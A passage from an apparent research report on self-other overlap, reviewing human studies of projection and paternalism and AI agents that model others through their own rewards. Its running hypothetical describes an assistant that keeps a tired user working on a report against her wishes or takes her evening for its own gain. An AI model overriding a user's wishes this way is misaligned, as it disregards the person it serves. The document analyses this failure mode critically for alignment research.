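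The result for mothers is less secure on a second measure. Kirsch and colleagues also compared the mothers' ratings with those they gave when they only watched the touch and felt nothing themselves, in case a mother simply sees touch on her own child's arm differently. The difference averaged 13.4 points for mothers beside their own child and 2.5 for the others. This gap is similar to the one on the first measure, but the Bayes factor was only 1.5, compared with 10.7 on the first. A factor of 1.5 means the data were only one and a half times as likely if the groups differed as if they did not. Kirsch and colleagues ran the mothers' experiment only once and did not preregister it, so it needs repeating.

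They doubt that the bias is simply a failure of empathy. A mother may be looking ahead to what her child will need, as in their example of the extra layer of clothing. She may also be setting an example, since children look to their parents for how to react to something new. Or mothers may judge their own children out of habit and think more carefully about a child they don't know.

The first two explanations may account for why mothers have the habit, but they don't make it a good way to judge how pleasant the touch had been for the child, which was the mothers' task in the experiment. But the experiment measured how far a mother's ratings moved with her own sensations. It didn't compare those ratings with what the child reported, so it didn't show that mothers understood their own children less well. A mother could rely more on her own sensations and still be more accurate, because she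 knows her child. Kirsch and colleagues cite research on married couples in which people who projected more also showed more empathic understanding.

Mothers who described themselves as more sympathetic and concerned for others also tended to be more egocentric in the task. The correlation was 0.33 overall and 0.43 among those sitting with their own child. The group was small, so this is weak evidence, and some mothers showed no egocentric bias at all. Still, the correlations don't support the hope that people who care more will project less.

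### Friends, spouses and a hidden mouse

Friends show a similar pattern when they have to keep track of what the other person can see. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) seated two students on opposite sides of a grid of shelves, and one of them, the director, told the other which objects to move. The listener could see every object and knew which shelves were closed on the director's side. When the director asked for "the mouse", the listener might see a computer mouse on an open shelf and a toy mouse on a closed one, but the director could only mean the computer mouse.

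Ninety-six listeners took part, each paired with a friend or a stranger. They were about equally likely to glance at the hidden object with a friend (63%) as with a stranger (65%). But listeners paired with a friend took longer to correct themselves, and they moved the hidden object on 24% of trials, compared with 15% for listeners paired with a stranger. Friendship seems to have weakened the correction without affecting the initial egocentric interpretation. Savitsky and colleagues think people keep track of a stranger's perspective because they expect it to differ from their own, and do so less with a friend because they expect a similar perspective.

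In two more experiments, speakers read out ambiguous phrases, trying to convey one of four meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express irritation, interest, suspicion of an affair or a playful guess about a surprise party. Speakers then estimated how many of their ten phrases each listener had understood. Among 24 married couples, together for an average of 14 years, speakers expected their spouse to understand more phrases than strangers would, but spouses and strangers did not differ significantly. Listening spouses were also more confident than strangers, though confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Among 60 students, friends understood slightly more than strangers, but the difference was much smaller than speakers expected.

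The experiments concern knowledge and intended meaning, so their findings may not hold for wants. Savitsky and colleagues also point out that closeness can help. Friends may feel freer to ask what the other meant, and assuming a shared perspective saves time when they do share one. A chef and a sous-chef can run a kitchen with few words, but they go wrong when they assume that they will understand each other equally well about something else. Similarly, an assistant that had learned to predict how a user likes her reports written could wrongly assume that it can predict equally well how she likes to spend her evenings.

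### Shared codes for one's own view and other people's

The studies of mothers and friends measure behaviour, and closeness is only a rough stand-in for overlap between representations. In *Default egocentrism*, Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023) looked for the overlap directly by scanning the brains of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, with usable data from 23 of them. The students rated their support for 30 political and social policies and estimated how much an ordinary student at the university would support each one. The two ratings correlated at 0.70, and the students overestimated support for their own positions by an average of 11.4 points out of 100.

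The researchers then trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether a student supported, opposed or was neutral about a policy. They focused on the default mode network, a group of regions that people use when they think about themselves and about others. A program trained only on the students' own views could also classify their estimates of other people's views better than chance, and vice versa. The brain therefore seems to encode "I support this" and "they support this" in partly the same way. Classification from one type of view to the other was more accurate for students who saw more overlap between their own views and other people's.

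This is the closest human parallel to self-other overlap in a language model, but it is unclear whether a shared code leads people to project or projection makes the codes look shared. A student who thinks everyone agrees with her about abortion gives the same answer about the same topic twice, so any brain activity specific to that topic would help the program succeed both times. With only 23 people, the study can't rule this out.

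### Training people to keep self and other apart

A training experiment gives better evidence about cause, though it tests whether separating self from other helps, not whether merging them harms. Santiesteban, White and colleagues (2012) tested two theories in *Training social cognition*. According to the first, people understand others by internally copying what they do, so practice at imitation should improve their understanding. According to the second, understanding others depends on telling one's own intentions apart from theirs, so practice at resisting imitation should help.

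Researchers randomly assigned 53 adults to one of three kinds of training, each lasting about 40 minutes. The first group watched videos of a hand lifting a finger and lifted the same finger themselves. The second group lifted the other finger, so they had to resist copying the hand. The third group followed a similar rule with coloured dots instead of a hand, so they practised self-control without having to resist copying another person. The next day, all three groups did a version of the shelf task in which an object hidden from the director could be mistaken for the one the director meant.

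Participants were right on only 56% of the trials with a competing hidden object, compared with about 90% of the other trials. People who had practised resisting imitation did significantly better on the harder trials than either of the other groups. The training made no difference on a test of understanding what characters in short stories were thinking, although each theory had predicted that one kind of training would help. Santiesteban and colleagues note that readers of the stories have less need to keep their own perspective separate from the characters', which may explain why the two tests gave different results.

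The experiment was small, with fewer than 20 people in each group. It had no untrained group and no tests before training, so it can't show whether practising imitation made people worse than they would otherwise have been. The group that trained with coloured dots also resisted imitation faster than the imitators did, though with more errors. That group didn't share the gain on the shelf task, so better resistance to imitation can't be the whole explanation for the gain. *Training self-other distinction facilitates perspective taking in young children* extends the approach to three- to six-year-olds, with 25 children in each group. The effect of training was again significant, but only just (p = 0.044).

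The available evidence suggests that separating self and other better doesn't make people colder. *Self–other control processes in social cognition* (de Guzman, Bird and colleagues, 2016) argues that empathy depends on a balance between representing oneself and representing other people. In experiments by de Guzman's group, training in self-other control through movement tasks increased both a bodily measure of empathic response and people's own reports of empathy. For AI design, this suggests that concern for others doesn't have to rely on confusing them with oneself.

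### The leak in the other direction

Resisting imitation requires people to keep someone else's movement from influencing their own action, whereas following the director requires them to keep their own view from influencing their estimate of the director's. If training people to resist imitation really improves how well they follow the director, the same process may prevent both kinds of influence. When it fails to prevent the other person's influence on oneself, the result is altercentric bias. In the touch experiment, for example, a participant who feels cotton while watching a scourer on her partner's arm may rate the cotton as less pleasant than she otherwise would.

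People with mirror-touch synaesthesia are an extreme case because they feel touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. They also report more empathy than other people. In most people, this leak from other to self is weaker and less reliable than egocentric bias. Kirsch and colleagues found it in their first group of strangers but not in the second, and found only slight evidence of it among mothers. Compared with how the same touch felt alone, the second group's ratings moved 7.4 points away from the partner's experience. For example, cotton felt nicer when the partner was touched with a scourer. Kirsch and colleagues count this as a sensory-controlled altercentric bias, but it is a contrast between self and other, which is the opposite of the other's experience leaking into one's own.

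Mothers showed almost the same altercentric bias beside their own child (3.3 points) as beside an unfamiliar one (3.0). If closeness simply blended the two representations, this bias should have grown along with the egocentric one. It may not have grown because a person has much better evidence about her own skin than about someone else's, which makes her own rating harder to shift. An AI system may have no equally direct evidence of its own goals, so developers shouldn't assume that its biases would be as one-sided.

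They would also need to measure the two biases separately, as *Emotional Ego- and Altercentric Biases in High-Functioning Autism Spectrum Disorder* argues for experiments on people. If researchers score one bias by comparing it with the other, a person with strong biases of both kinds can look like someone with neither. The study therefore added a condition in which participants judged another person's emotions without being involved in the situation.

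### Whether closeness is the cause

Experimenters can't assign people to be mothers or spouses, so the studies of existing relationships can't rule out other explanations. Friends may be more relaxed than strangers, and a mother may pay attention to different things when her own child is beside her. A stronger test would create the closeness, as did an earlier experiment that Savitsky and colleagues cite. Groups that had done a friendship-building exercise overestimated their ability to communicate covertly more than groups of strangers did. That suggests closeness can cause overconfidence about being understood, but it doesn't show that closeness makes people read their own wants into others.

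Other evidence links overconfidence to a sense of overlap with others. Cheek (2015), in *Taking perspective the next time around*, describes work by Vorauer and Cameron on people who highly value interdependence and equality. These people tended to include close others in their idea of themselves, which statistically accounted for their belief that those others could read their thoughts and feelings. Cheek suggests that taking someone's perspective could make it harder to do so next time, because it increases the sense of overlap, but his commentary includes no new experiment to test this.

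A recent experiment complicates the idea that empathy merges self and other. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct effects of empathy on self–other processing*, randomly assigned 52 adults to listen to an interview with a bereaved student called Lin while either imagining Lin's feelings or staying as objective as possible. Participants then learned to associate one shape with themselves, one with Lin and one with the interviewer, and judged whether pairs of shapes and names matched. People usually respond faster and more accurately to the shape that stands for themselves, and this advantage should shrink if empathy merges self and other.

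In the group told to empathise, people's speed and their readiness to answer "yes" differed less between their own shape and the others. But that group was also better at telling all the shapes apart, and a brain signal between 500 and 700 milliseconds after each pair appeared differed more between self and Lin. Lo and colleagues conclude that empathy blurred self and other in some stages of processing and sharpened the distinction in others. The groups were small, and the improvement across all the shapes could partly reflect greater effort or better mood, since the empathising group also reported more positive feelings. Even so, the results suggest that overlap shouldn't be treated as a single quantity. Training that brought an AI's representations of itself and its user closer together in one layer could leave them distinct in another, and its effect on projection might depend on which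 layer the system used to work out what the user wanted.

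## How people who care for others impose their own wishes

The experiments on closeness asked people what someone else felt, saw or meant. The mothers whose own sensations influenced their ratings of their child's did not have to decide anything for the child. Parents, spouses and officials often do decide for other people, and usually mean well. They want to help, but they still need some idea of what would be good for the other person. If that idea comes from their own preferences, more goodwill can make the result worse, just as more concern made the assistant push harder for a finished report.

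### Parents and their unfulfilled ambitions

Freud and Jung both wrote that parents want their children to live out dreams the parents never achieved. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2013), in *My Child Redeems My Broken Dreams*, report the first empirical test of this idea. They expected this wish mainly in parents who see their child as part of themselves, because such parents may experience the child's success as partly their own.

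Seventy-three Dutch parents of children aged 8 to 15 took part online, and 89% of them were mothers. They first chose which of seven pictures of overlapping circles best described their relationship with their child, which gave a score from 1 (the child is not part of the self at all) to 7 (the child is completely part of the self). The average was 3.6. The researchers then randomly assigned 32 parents to list two ambitions they had failed to achieve and explain why these had mattered to them. The other 41 did the same for ambitions that acquaintances had failed to achieve. Finally, all the parents rated from 1 to 7 how much they hoped their child would reach goals that they themselves had not.

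Among parents who had written about their own ambitions, each extra point of overlap was associated with a 0.67-point increase in this hope (p = 0.006). A parent one standard deviation above average overlap would score about 1.7 points higher than one who was one standard deviation below. Among parents who had written about acquaintances, overlap had no detectable association with this hope (slope = −0.09). The two slopes differed significantly (p = 0.015).

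Overlap predicted the hope only when parents had one of their own disappointments in mind. If AI systems behave similarly, a merged system could look harmless in every test that doesn't engage its own goals. For example, an assistant with no stake in which film its user watches may recommend films well, but still push her to finish her report because it has a stake in that.

The random assignment covered only what the parents wrote about, so parents who reported more overlap may have differed in other ways, such as in how involved they were in their child's life. The sample was also small, and the average hope was 3.2, below the middle of the scale, so the wish was generally not strong. Brummelman and colleagues measured what parents hoped for, but not whether they acted on it or what the children wanted. A child may share the parent's wish, as when a woman who never got to go to university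 has a daughter who longs to go.

Still, the hope need not involve a mistake about the child. A father can know that his son dislikes the piano and keep hoping he will become the pianist his father failed to be. The father's care would be distorted even though his belief is right, because he takes his standard of a good life from himself.

### Relatives who decide for a patient

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors often turn to a relative, known as a surrogate. Under US law, surrogates are supposed to follow the substituted judgment standard, which means making the decision the patient would have made. A surrogate who projects their own wishes onto the patient fails to do this.

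Researchers test surrogates with patients who can still answer, because an unconscious patient cannot say whether the surrogate got it right. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains the method. Researchers describe an imaginary illness to the patients, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. The patients say which treatments they would want, and the surrogates separately predict their answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

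The 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how patients' answers were distributed. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate who assumed that everyone refuses would be right 68% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The finding about discussion is also less settled than it looks. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review that found a median accuracy of 71%, includes a 1994 study that linked prior discussion to considerably better predictions. It also includes a 1997 study in which surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher. Conversation may help when it covers the relevant topics, which a general chat about dying may not.

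The errors lean towards the surrogates' own wishes. Fagerlin et al. (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, found that surrogates' own preferences accounted for more of the variation in their answers than the patients' actual preferences did. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, found the same reliance among 2,750 married couples in their mid-sixties. When a wife has no idea what her husband would want, her own wishes are a reasonable guide, for the reasons Dawes gave. But these couples had usually had decades to learn each other's wishes, and a wife's answer still depended more on her own wishes than on her husband's.

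Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, compared surrogates' wrong predictions with what the surrogates wanted for the patient, which may differ from what they would want for themselves. Of 144 surrogates who wrongly predicted whether a seriously ill patient would want resuscitation, 62.5% had given their own wish for the patient. Of 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would put longer life before pain relief, 88.4% had done so. If wishes were evenly divided between the two options, about half would match by chance, so 62.5% shows a modest tendency to project and 88.4% a strong one. These figures leave out surrogates whose projection gave the right answer, so they can't show whether projecting made surrogates less accurate overall.

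Goal misattribution could explain the results of all these studies. Surrogates may want to do what the patient would have wanted but misjudge what that is. To find out whether surrogates would follow the patient's wishes if they knew them, researchers have to ask separately what the patient would choose and what the surrogate would decide for them. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) did this with 153 British adults in relationships.

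Participants imagined an illness that would kill the patient without a gruelling treatment. The treatment could restore the patient's health, but if it failed, it would leave the patient bedbound in one story and permanently unaware in the other. The chance of success fell from 90% to 10% in steps of ten percentage points, and participants said at each step whether they would accept the treatment. They did this once for themselves, once on behalf of their partner, and once to predict what their partner would choose.

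On average, people predicted that their partner would choose much as they would themselves. But when deciding for their partner, they accepted treatment at odds about 5 percentage points worse than the worst they thought the partner would accept, and about 7 points worse than the worst they would accept for themselves. Correcting their predictions would not have stopped them, because they were already going against those predictions. People who believed they knew their partner's wishes well, or who had discussed the subject, did not follow their predictions significantly more closely. The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers did not compare the predictions with the partners' own answers.

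Batteux and colleagues describe interviews that help explain the gap. Surrogates say they try to follow the patient's wishes, but they also feel responsible for keeping the patient alive and struggle to set aside their own wish not to lose someone they love. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of an algorithm that predicts what a patient would want. The other five said they would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's wishes.

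They may have a point, since British law asks surrogates to consider both the patient's wishes and the patient's best interests, and what people want when healthy may not be good for them when they are ill. But a surrogate still has to judge what the patient's best interests are, and the studies of prediction suggest that she will look first to her own preferences.

### Restricting what strangers can choose

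Grief and family duty complicate surrogate decisions. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) removed both by having people decide for strangers, in choices that did not affect the deciders' own pay. Each of the 303 participants, whom the researchers call Choice Architects, decided which options a stranger could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, €3 today plus €10 in six months, or €5 today plus €1 in six months. A Choice Architect could remove options as long as one remained, or could leave them all and advise against one. The stranger received his favourite of the remaining options.

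Choice Architects removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. Thirty-eight per cent never removed an option. When they removed one from a stranger's choices, they said in 65% of cases that this left him better off, and one explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

People can draw on their own experience in two ways when they protect others like this. Someone who knows that she grabs money too soon may remove the tempting option to save the stranger from the same mistake. Ambuehl and colleagues call this mistakes-projective paternalism, and it implies that the least patient Choice Architects should impose the most patience. They call it ideals-projective paternalism when she instead treats her own ideal as the right one for him, in which case the most patient Choice Architects should be the strictest.

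Several days before the laboratory session, the Choice Architects had chosen between earlier and later payments for themselves. Among those who ever restricted anyone, the most patient let a stranger take about €1.04 less on the day than the least patient did, out of a possible difference of €5. When they had to pick a single option for the stranger, the gap grew to €1.59. So patient and impatient people differed in what they thought was good for a stranger, not just in how willing they were to interfere. Their views on public policy followed a similar pattern. The participants lived in Germany, and smokers among them were less supportive than non-smokers of a higher tobacco tax in Switzerland, even though other people would pay it.

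Ideals-projective paternalism, as Ambuehl and colleagues define it, covers both errors that matter for AI. A patient Choice Architect may believe that strangers share her values, which is goal misattribution, or that they ought to, which is distorted care. Goal misattribution appears to play a large part. The least patient Choice Architects expected strangers to take about €1.27 more on the day than the most patient did, a clear false consensus effect. When the researchers held these expectations constant, the link between a Choice Architect's own patience and the limit she imposed fell by about half, to €0.54, and was only marginally significant. When they also allowed for measurement error, the link was no longer significant. This evidence is correlational, and what a stranger would choose is not the same as what would be good for him, but it suggests that many of these people imposed their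 own wishes partly because they thought the strangers had similar ones.

As a result, patient Choice Architects' restrictions affected a larger share of strangers than impatient ones' did, although the patient Choice Architects did not expect this. In the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how restrictive they had been, compared with 9.0% in the least patient quarter. Most Choice Architects overestimated how restrictive they had been, but Ambuehl and colleagues treat that finding with caution because people guessing how others will choose tend to spread their guesses too evenly across the options.

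Choice Architects cared what the stranger thought of his own impatience. They let an impatient stranger who was happy with it take €0.31 more on the day than one who regretted it. But neither this kind of information nor figures on what people actually chose weakened the false consensus effect, or the link between a Choice Architect's own patience and the patience she imposed. Krueger and Clement's students similarly kept projecting after seeing the correct answers.

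### Many people treated as one

An agent could know exactly what everyone wants and accept each person's own standard of a good life, but still treat people badly by regarding them all as parts of a single person. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made this complaint about utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare overall.

Giving up a pleasant evening for a better week is sensible because the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. According to Rawls, classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning from one life to a whole society through an imagined spectator with perfect sympathy, who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and balances them as one person would. When one person loses and another gains more, the spectator sees a small sacrifice within a single life. This overlooks the fact that the loss and the gain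 belong to different people, which philosophers call the separateness of persons.

The spectator is close to an ideal version of a merged AI. He makes no mistake about what people want, and he gives their welfare the same weight as his own, as proponents of merging hope an AI will do. Suppose the assistant also serves a colleague of the woman with the report. If she works until midnight, she loses 2 units of welfare and her colleague, who can then start early, gains 3. An assistant that simply adds these up keeps her at her desk because the net gain is 1. Better information would not change the decision, since the figures are already accurate.

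The sum leaves out who bears the loss and whether she agreed to it. People may trade their own evenings for their own mornings, but neither her colleague nor the assistant may give up her evening without asking her. The assistant can make the same mistake when it is the one that gains. If it counted her life as part of its own, it could take her evening to get a report finished as calmly as she might give up an evening for herself.

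Utilitarians reply that adding up welfare doesn't require confusing people with one another. Someone can see two people as entirely distinct, think that both matter equally, and conclude that a large gain to one justifies a small loss to the other. Most people accept some trade-offs of this kind. When hospital staff wake a surgeon to save a stranger's life, they disturb one person for another's benefit, and few would say they have failed to see the two as separate people.

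The economist John Harsanyi gave the reply a more formal basis. Suppose a person who cares only about their own prospects has an equal chance of turning out to be the woman or her colleague. Working until midnight has an expected gain of ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = 0.5, so this person would choose it. They reach the same answer as the spectator, even though they know they will be only one of the two. Rawls rejects the equal odds. He argues that people choosing the basic terms of their society without knowing their own place in it would have no grounds for assigning such probabilities, and would protect whoever ended up worst off. That standard rules out the late night if losing the evening would leave the woman worse off than her colleague.

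Derek Parfit offers a different defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that a person's identity over time consists only of physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. On this view, the boundary between two people is less deep than it seems, which weakens the objection to offsetting one person's losses with another's gains. But the argument also implies that a single life is less unified, so it could equally make people more cautious about sacrificing their present selves for their distant future ones.

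The utilitarian reply shows that adding up welfare need not rest on a confusion, but it doesn't defend an agent whose adding up does. A utilitarian who keeps people distinct can still ask the woman whether she minds, make it up to her next week, and notice if she is the one who loses out every time. An agent that encodes her and her colleague in nearly the same way may have trouble telling which of them lost out. Even designers who think only total welfare matters therefore have a practical reason to make an AI keep track of who bears each loss.

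### What better information would cure

The relatives who predicted wrongly and the Choice Architects who expected strangers to resemble them made errors of belief. Better information can in principle correct such errors if people give it enough weight, but the Choice Architects mostly did not.

The parents in Brummelman's study made a different mistake if their ambition did not suit their child, because they judged the child's life by the wrong standard of good. Any Choice Architect who knew that a stranger preferred money now, and removed that option because patience is a virtue, made the same mistake. Such people may already know what the other person wants, but showing them how their choice affects that person can help. A father who wants his son to be happy, and assumes that the piano will make him so, may give up the plan when he sees the boy miserable at every lesson. He will not give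 it up for that reason if he wants a pianist in the family however unhappy it makes his son.

The surrogates who accepted more treatment than they thought their partner would want are harder to classify. If they believed survival was better for the partner whatever the partner said, they applied the wrong standard, at least by the rule of substituted judgment. If they wanted to spare themselves bereavement, they made the wrong trade-off by letting their own loss outweigh the partner's wishes. Batteux and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people were also more cautious with strangers' lives than with their own, which suggests fear of bereavement can't be the whole explanation.

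If Rawls is right, his spectator makes a wrong trade-off that more facts about people's wishes would not correct. Such facts also would not correct an agent that understood a person's good perfectly but took the benefit for itself, a worry that critics have raised about merging in language models. The assistant with two users would need a rule about when it may make one of them worse off to help the other, such as a rule that it must ask the woman before it uses her evening.

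## Artificial agents that value others' outcomes by their own reward

Parents and surrogates have mixed motives, so researchers have to infer from these people's choices how much they projected. A few artificial agents are programmed to project. They judge another agent's situation with a value function learned from their own rewards, so researchers can trace the error from the first step to the final choice.

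### Swapping places with a cat

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) wanted to stop a learning agent from harming bystanders its reward doesn't account for, as when a cleaning robot vacuums the cat. They started from the golden rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you.

In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest Q. Empathic Deep Q-learning adds a second network, Q_emp, and the agent acts on that one instead. Apart from occasional random moves, each round has seven steps:

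1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q_emp.
2. It receives its own reward, r, and observes the new situation, s′.
3. It uses that reward to update Q.
4. It constructs an imaginary situation, s″, which is the same as s′ except that it and the other agent have swapped places.
5. It uses Q to work out the best it could expect from the other agent's place.
6. It mixes this figure with its own prospects, using a selfishness weight β between 0 and 1.
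7. It moves Q_emp towards the result.

The mixture in step 6 is

β · [r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + (1 − β) · γ max Q(s″, a),

where γ discounts later rewards, as before, and each "max" picks the best available action. With β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0 the agent pursues only what it takes to be the other's reward. The other agent's real reward does not appear anywhere in the formula.

Bussmann and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived less well, because getting rid of the cat removes the only danger in the room. They eventually learned to survive without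 harming the cat.

In the second world, a robot and a human share nine batteries. Each agent's first battery is worth 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot with four batteries would gain only 0.6 from a fifth, while a human with none would gain 1, so a robot that imagines itself in the human's place has a reason to leave some behind. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller total value divided by the sum of both totals. If the robot took six batteries and the human three, their totals would be 4.5 and 2.7, and equality would be 0.75. Equality was highest at a selfishness of 0.5. Fully selfish robots hoarded batteries, and robots with a selfishness of 0.25 ended up with fewer than the human.

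These were demonstrations, with five runs of each setting. Hand-written code swapped the robot's place with the other party's, and it gave the robot the cat's position even when the cat was out of sight. The designers also made the robot's projections accurate by having collisions damage the robot and the cat by the same rule, and batteries lose value at the same rate for the human and the robot. The experiments show that swapping places can produce considerate behaviour when both parties value the same things, but they don't test what happens when the parties differ.

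Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is limited when agents have different rewards. A fall from a height is bad for almost anything with a body, but two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting, and a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall while a cat does not. They describe the golden rule as projecting one's desires onto another agent and trying to honour them. When rewards differ, they suggest following the "platinum rule" of treating others as *they* would like to be treated, which would require inferring the others' values from their behaviour. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when something has gone badly for it.

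### More altruism, same mistake

Suppose the assistant and its tired user value the outcomes differently. Continuing with the report is worth +5 to the assistant and −8 to the user, and stopping is worth 0 to both. These numbers, and the arithmetic based on them, are this report's own.

An assistant built like the robot imagines itself in the user's position, with an unfinished report. It values that situation by its own standards, so it scores continuing at +5 for her as well as for itself. Weighting its own score by β and hers by 1 − β gives 5β + 5(1 − β), which equals 5 however selfish the assistant is. An assistant that knew she actually values continuing at −8 would get 5β − 8(1 − β).

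| Selfishness (β) | Score for continuing, with projection | Score for continuing, with her real values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | +5 |
| 0.75 | +5 | +1.75 |
| 0.5 | +5 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | +5 | −4.75 |
| 0 | +5 | −8 |

The accurate assistant lets her stop once its selfishness, β, falls below 8/13, or about 0.62. The projecting assistant keeps her at her desk whatever the value of β. A developer who saw this might conclude that it was too selfish and lower β, but its behavior would not change. Even at β = 0, when it aims only at what it takes to be her good, it leaves her 8 worse off.

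The same program can get other decisions right. Suppose the assistant controls a robot arm that is about to knock hot coffee over her hand. The spill would not reduce the assistant's own reward, but it has learned a reward of −10 for damage to its own parts. After the swap it scores the spill at −10 for her, so with selfishness β at 0.5 the total is −5 and it moves the cup. If a burn is about that bad for her, lowering β makes the assistant more careful for the right reason. Tests that involved only physical harm would make the method appear to work and would miss the problem with the report.

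Including the user's tiredness in the swap might help. The battery experiment did this with the number of batteries each party had, so the robot could allow for a difference in circumstances. But the assistant would need a value for being tired, and it has never learned one. Bussmann and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, that an agent may imagine situations it has never been in, and suggest rewarding it for visiting similar ones. That works for a robot that can go and stand where the cat stood, but not for the assistant, which cannot make itself tired.

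They also mention a "silver rule", under which an agent would project only its negative rewards. In the example, the assistant would no longer count its own +5 as a benefit to her. Continuing would score 5β, which is 2.5 when selfishness (β) is 0.5 and 0 when it is 0, the same as stopping. More altruism would therefore weaken the incentive to continue, but the −8 would still be missing, so the assistant would never have a positive reason to let her rest.

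### Working out a goal from one's own way of acting

An agent can use itself as a model of others without assuming that they want what it wants. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Self Other-Modeling for games in which two players can see the whole board but not each other's goals. Each player has a policy, a network that gives the probability of every move, based on the player's position, its own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. To form that estimate, the agent runs its own policy from the other player's position and looks for the goal that best explains the move it has just seen:

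estimated goal = the z that maximises π(observed move | other's position, z).

Here π is the agent's own policy, and z ranges over a fixed list of possible goals. The full version also includes the agent's own goal. At the start of each game, the agent weights every goal on the list equally, so its own goal gets no advantage.

In the coin game, each player is assigned one of three colours. Both players gain from coins in either player's colour and lose from coins in the third. Agents using the method collected more coins in their partner's colour than in the third. Agents that did not explicitly estimate their partner's goal collected the two colours in equal numbers, even though some could predict about half of their partner's moves.

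In the competitive recipe game, ingredients were scarce and only one player could complete its recipe. Agents using the method won about 75–80% of games against the rival agents, but lost heavily to an agent that was told its opponent's recipe. Using itself as a model of the other player helped the agent here too, but it used what it learned to beat that player, whereas in the coin game the shared reward gave it a reason to help.

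Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal and kept to it until the end in roughly 60–80% of cases. In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch while the other went through a door. An agent could recognise what its partner was doing only after learning both roles, and its advantage over the rival methods was smaller in this game.

The method assumes that the other player's goals lead to actions in the same way as the agent's own. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer needs this kind of assumption, and the method takes it from the agent's own policy. Raileanu and colleagues leave cases in which the other player is not "just like the self" to future work, including players with different rewards or different possible actions.

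Suppose a user is too tired to write her report and idly scrolls back to the first page. The assistant's list of possible goals contains only "finish the report" and "check the references". If the assistant itself would scroll back 5% of the time when finishing a report and 40% of the time when checking references, it will infer that she is checking references. Rest is not on the list, so no amount of evidence can lead the assistant to it. Adding rest would not be enough. If she keeps typing at midnight against her better judgment, an assistant that always acts on its own goals will conclude that she wants to finish.

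### Red balls for green ones

Senadeera and colleagues designed EMOTE for agents that have analogous goals but may want different things. They criticise Empathic Deep Q-learning for assuming that the other agent has the learner's values. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper, shows how a network could do this. One agent wants green pellets and watches another that wants red ones. The second agent moves left towards a red pellet, where the first would have moved down towards a green one. An "imagination network" redraws the scene with the colours swapped, so that the first agent would now move left too. The first agent then applies its own value function to the redrawn scene and takes the result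 as the second agent's value for the original scene. From these values it can work out the second agent's rewards.

Training penalises the imagination network for two things:

loss = (1 − δ) · (mismatch with the other's move) + δ · (change to the scene),

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ near 1, the network hardly changes the scene, and the inferred rewards become the learner's own. The method then projects in much the same way as Empathic Deep Q-learning.

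Senadeera and colleagues nevertheless found that high values of δ worked well, because most of a scene, such as the walls and floor, means the same to both agents. In one game, they first set δ to 1 so that the network learned to reproduce the scene, then let it make the changes that the other agent's moves required. This resembles the anchoring and adjustment that Epley and colleagues described in people.

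The tests used EMOTE within an earlier method that gives some weight to the other agent's inferred rewards. In two assistive games, the learner could take a small penalty to press a button that opened a door for the other agent. In two adversarial games, it could earn points by harming the other agent. The table compares a selfish learner, two versions of EMOTE, and a benchmark with a correct, hand-coded swap. One version of EMOTE redraws the scene cell by cell, and the other redraws it whole.

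| Game | Selfish learner | EMOTE, cell by cell | EMOTE, whole scene | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1: opened the door | 44% | 99% | 83% | 100% |
| Assistive 2: opened the door | 9% | 40% | 38% | 19% |
| Adversarial 1: harmed the other agent | 50% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Adversarial 2: harmed the other agent | 29% | 10% | 12% | 3% |

EMOTE made the learner more considerate in all four games, but in the last one the learner's win rate fell from 73% to between 44% and 47%. In the adversarial games, pressing the button reversed which agent could harm the other. The imagination network learned to reverse the button's state, usually drawing it as pressed when it was not and as unpressed when it was. This correctly matched the other agent's danger to the learner's own.

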